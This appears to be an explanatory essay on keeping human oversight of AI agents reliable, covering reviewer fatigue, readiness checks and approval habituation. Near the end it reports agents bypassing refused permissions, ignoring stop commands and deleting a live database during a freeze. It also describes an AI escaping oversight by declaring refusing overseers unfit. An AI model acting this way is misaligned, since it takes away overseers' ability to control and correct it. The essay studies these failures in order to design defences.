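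An employer can check whether the engineer has recovered without putting a real database at risk. The engineer can repeat the reaction test or judge a practice request with a known answer. This is an advantage of a separate readiness check over a system that learns only from live decisions.

A person who is less accurate than usual can still be worth asking if their errors are predictable. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, propose correcting an expert's answer instead of adopting or ignoring it:

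final answer = expert's answer + correction.

The correction depends on how far the expert's answer is from the model's own. For example, a weather forecast may follow daily changes well but always predict temperatures that are too high. On four streams of test data, the method had lower total costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

This method works only for numerical answers, so it could adjust a tired manager's cost estimate but not an approval. Sleep loss also makes people erratic, which is harder to correct than a steady bias. The method can also run into the same problem, because a useful expert looks bad while the system is still learning the correction, and the system stops learning it if it no longer consults that expert. Montreuil and colleagues reduce this risk by favouring experts about whom the system is still uncertain.

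### When more escalation makes a system less safe

People may also become unready because the agent asks them too much. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, *C*, and then gets worse:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − *C*).

With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews and reaches its floor of 20% after 65. Turan applied this pattern to 125 actions by coding agents, each with a risk score. The system escalated every action above a chosen score and let the others run. If it escalated too few, dangerous actions ran without review, and if it escalated too many, the reviewer became exhausted and approved dangerous actions.

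| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As escalation increases, safety therefore rises and then falls. Turan says that no real reviewers took part and that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages are also a poor target for ordinary work because Turan chose mostly hard cases. Turan classed 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block, whereas only about 7% of actions in OpenAI's Codex example needed approval.

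Even deciding which actions are dangerous was difficult. Turan had an AI model label the actions in the role of three different kinds of reviewer, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. A company that wants fewer escalations first has to agree on which ones to drop.

Records of real reviewers fit the idea that scrutiny declines, though over months instead of hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of this code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient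 toward all code.

The agents may have improved, in which case more approvals would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They think habit is more likely because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less, but better code would also need fewer comments.

Some people who get too many approval requests turn them off. Of 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompts didn't tell users enough to decide, such as a request to run a script that didn't show what the script would do. Cutting routine requests may therefore do more to keep people fit to decide than testing them once they are overloaded, provided the agent still asks before taking dangerous actions.

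### The objection that the AI gains power

Every fallback that lets the AI decide has a serious drawback, because the AI can then free itself from oversight by declaring its overseer unfit. This can happen without any bad intention. An AI rewarded for finishing tasks will finish more of them if it flags people who tend to refuse as unfit, and training could reinforce that habit. The AI also influences the evidence of a person's fitness, since it controls how many requests they get and how long the requests are.

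Unintentional errors also shift power from people to the model. With the check in the worked example, fit people would lose 5% of their decisions to the model. They would also get less practice, which could make them worse at the decisions they keep. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their system can reduce human oversight when it takes over from a person and is wrong.

A company can reduce this risk by keeping the check independent of the agent. Separate software should run the test, and people should set the pass mark beforehand. Someone other than the agent's developers should compare how often the check flags people who refuse requests and people who approve them. If it flags refusers more often, but they do no worse on practice cases with known answers, the check is biased.

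A failed check should never give the agent more authority than it had before. This rule is a stronger safeguard than independence, which doesn't determine who should decide after a correct flag. The agent can still wait, ask someone else, take a reversible step it already had permission to take, or stop. A false alarm then causes delay but gives the agent no extra power. In the worked example, the rule lowers accuracy by only 0.12 points at a base rate of 2%, and a colleague would have done better than the model anyway.

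The rule does more harm at night, when there may be no colleague available for a decision that can't wait. In that case, at a base rate of 20%, keeping the flagged person instead of using the model loses 3.4 points. During a cyberattack, waiting could be worse than letting either the flagged person or the model decide. A ready person should therefore decide in advance. For example, at 2 p.m. a security manager could authorise the agent to disconnect an infected server, but not wipe it, if nobody ready responds within five minutes. Turan argues that any such delegation should need consent, cover only certain kinds of decision and be easy to withdraw.

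People also need the right to overrule the system, as Mou and colleagues say. But if a flagged engineer can override the result, the check achieves nothing. A workable compromise is to let someone who fails the check refuse an action but not approve it. The groggy engineer can still stop the deletion, and if they insist that they are fit to approve it, a colleague can confirm. In the worked example, 490 of the 670 flagged people are fit, so most would be right to insist. Where stopping at once is dangerous, such as halfway through a migration, the refusal should trigger the planned safe stop.

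A refusal protects people only if the agent can't get round it. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists an agent that kept deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop, and another that deleted a live database during an explicit freeze. A refusal should therefore apply to the outcome, however the agent tries to reach it. Turan concludes that the only way to prevent an agent from bypassing its overseer is to run it without direct access to the files, network or systems it could damage. For the deletion of the old database, this means the agent never holds the database password, and separate software uses it only after a valid approval.

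The company should also be careful about what later versions of the agent learn from approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If the groggy engineer's eight-second "approve" is used in training as a sign of good work, the next version may learn to send similar requests at similar hours. Leaving out approvals from people who failed the check would remove some of the worst examples. But the check would then affect what the agent learns, which is another reason not to let the agent control the check.
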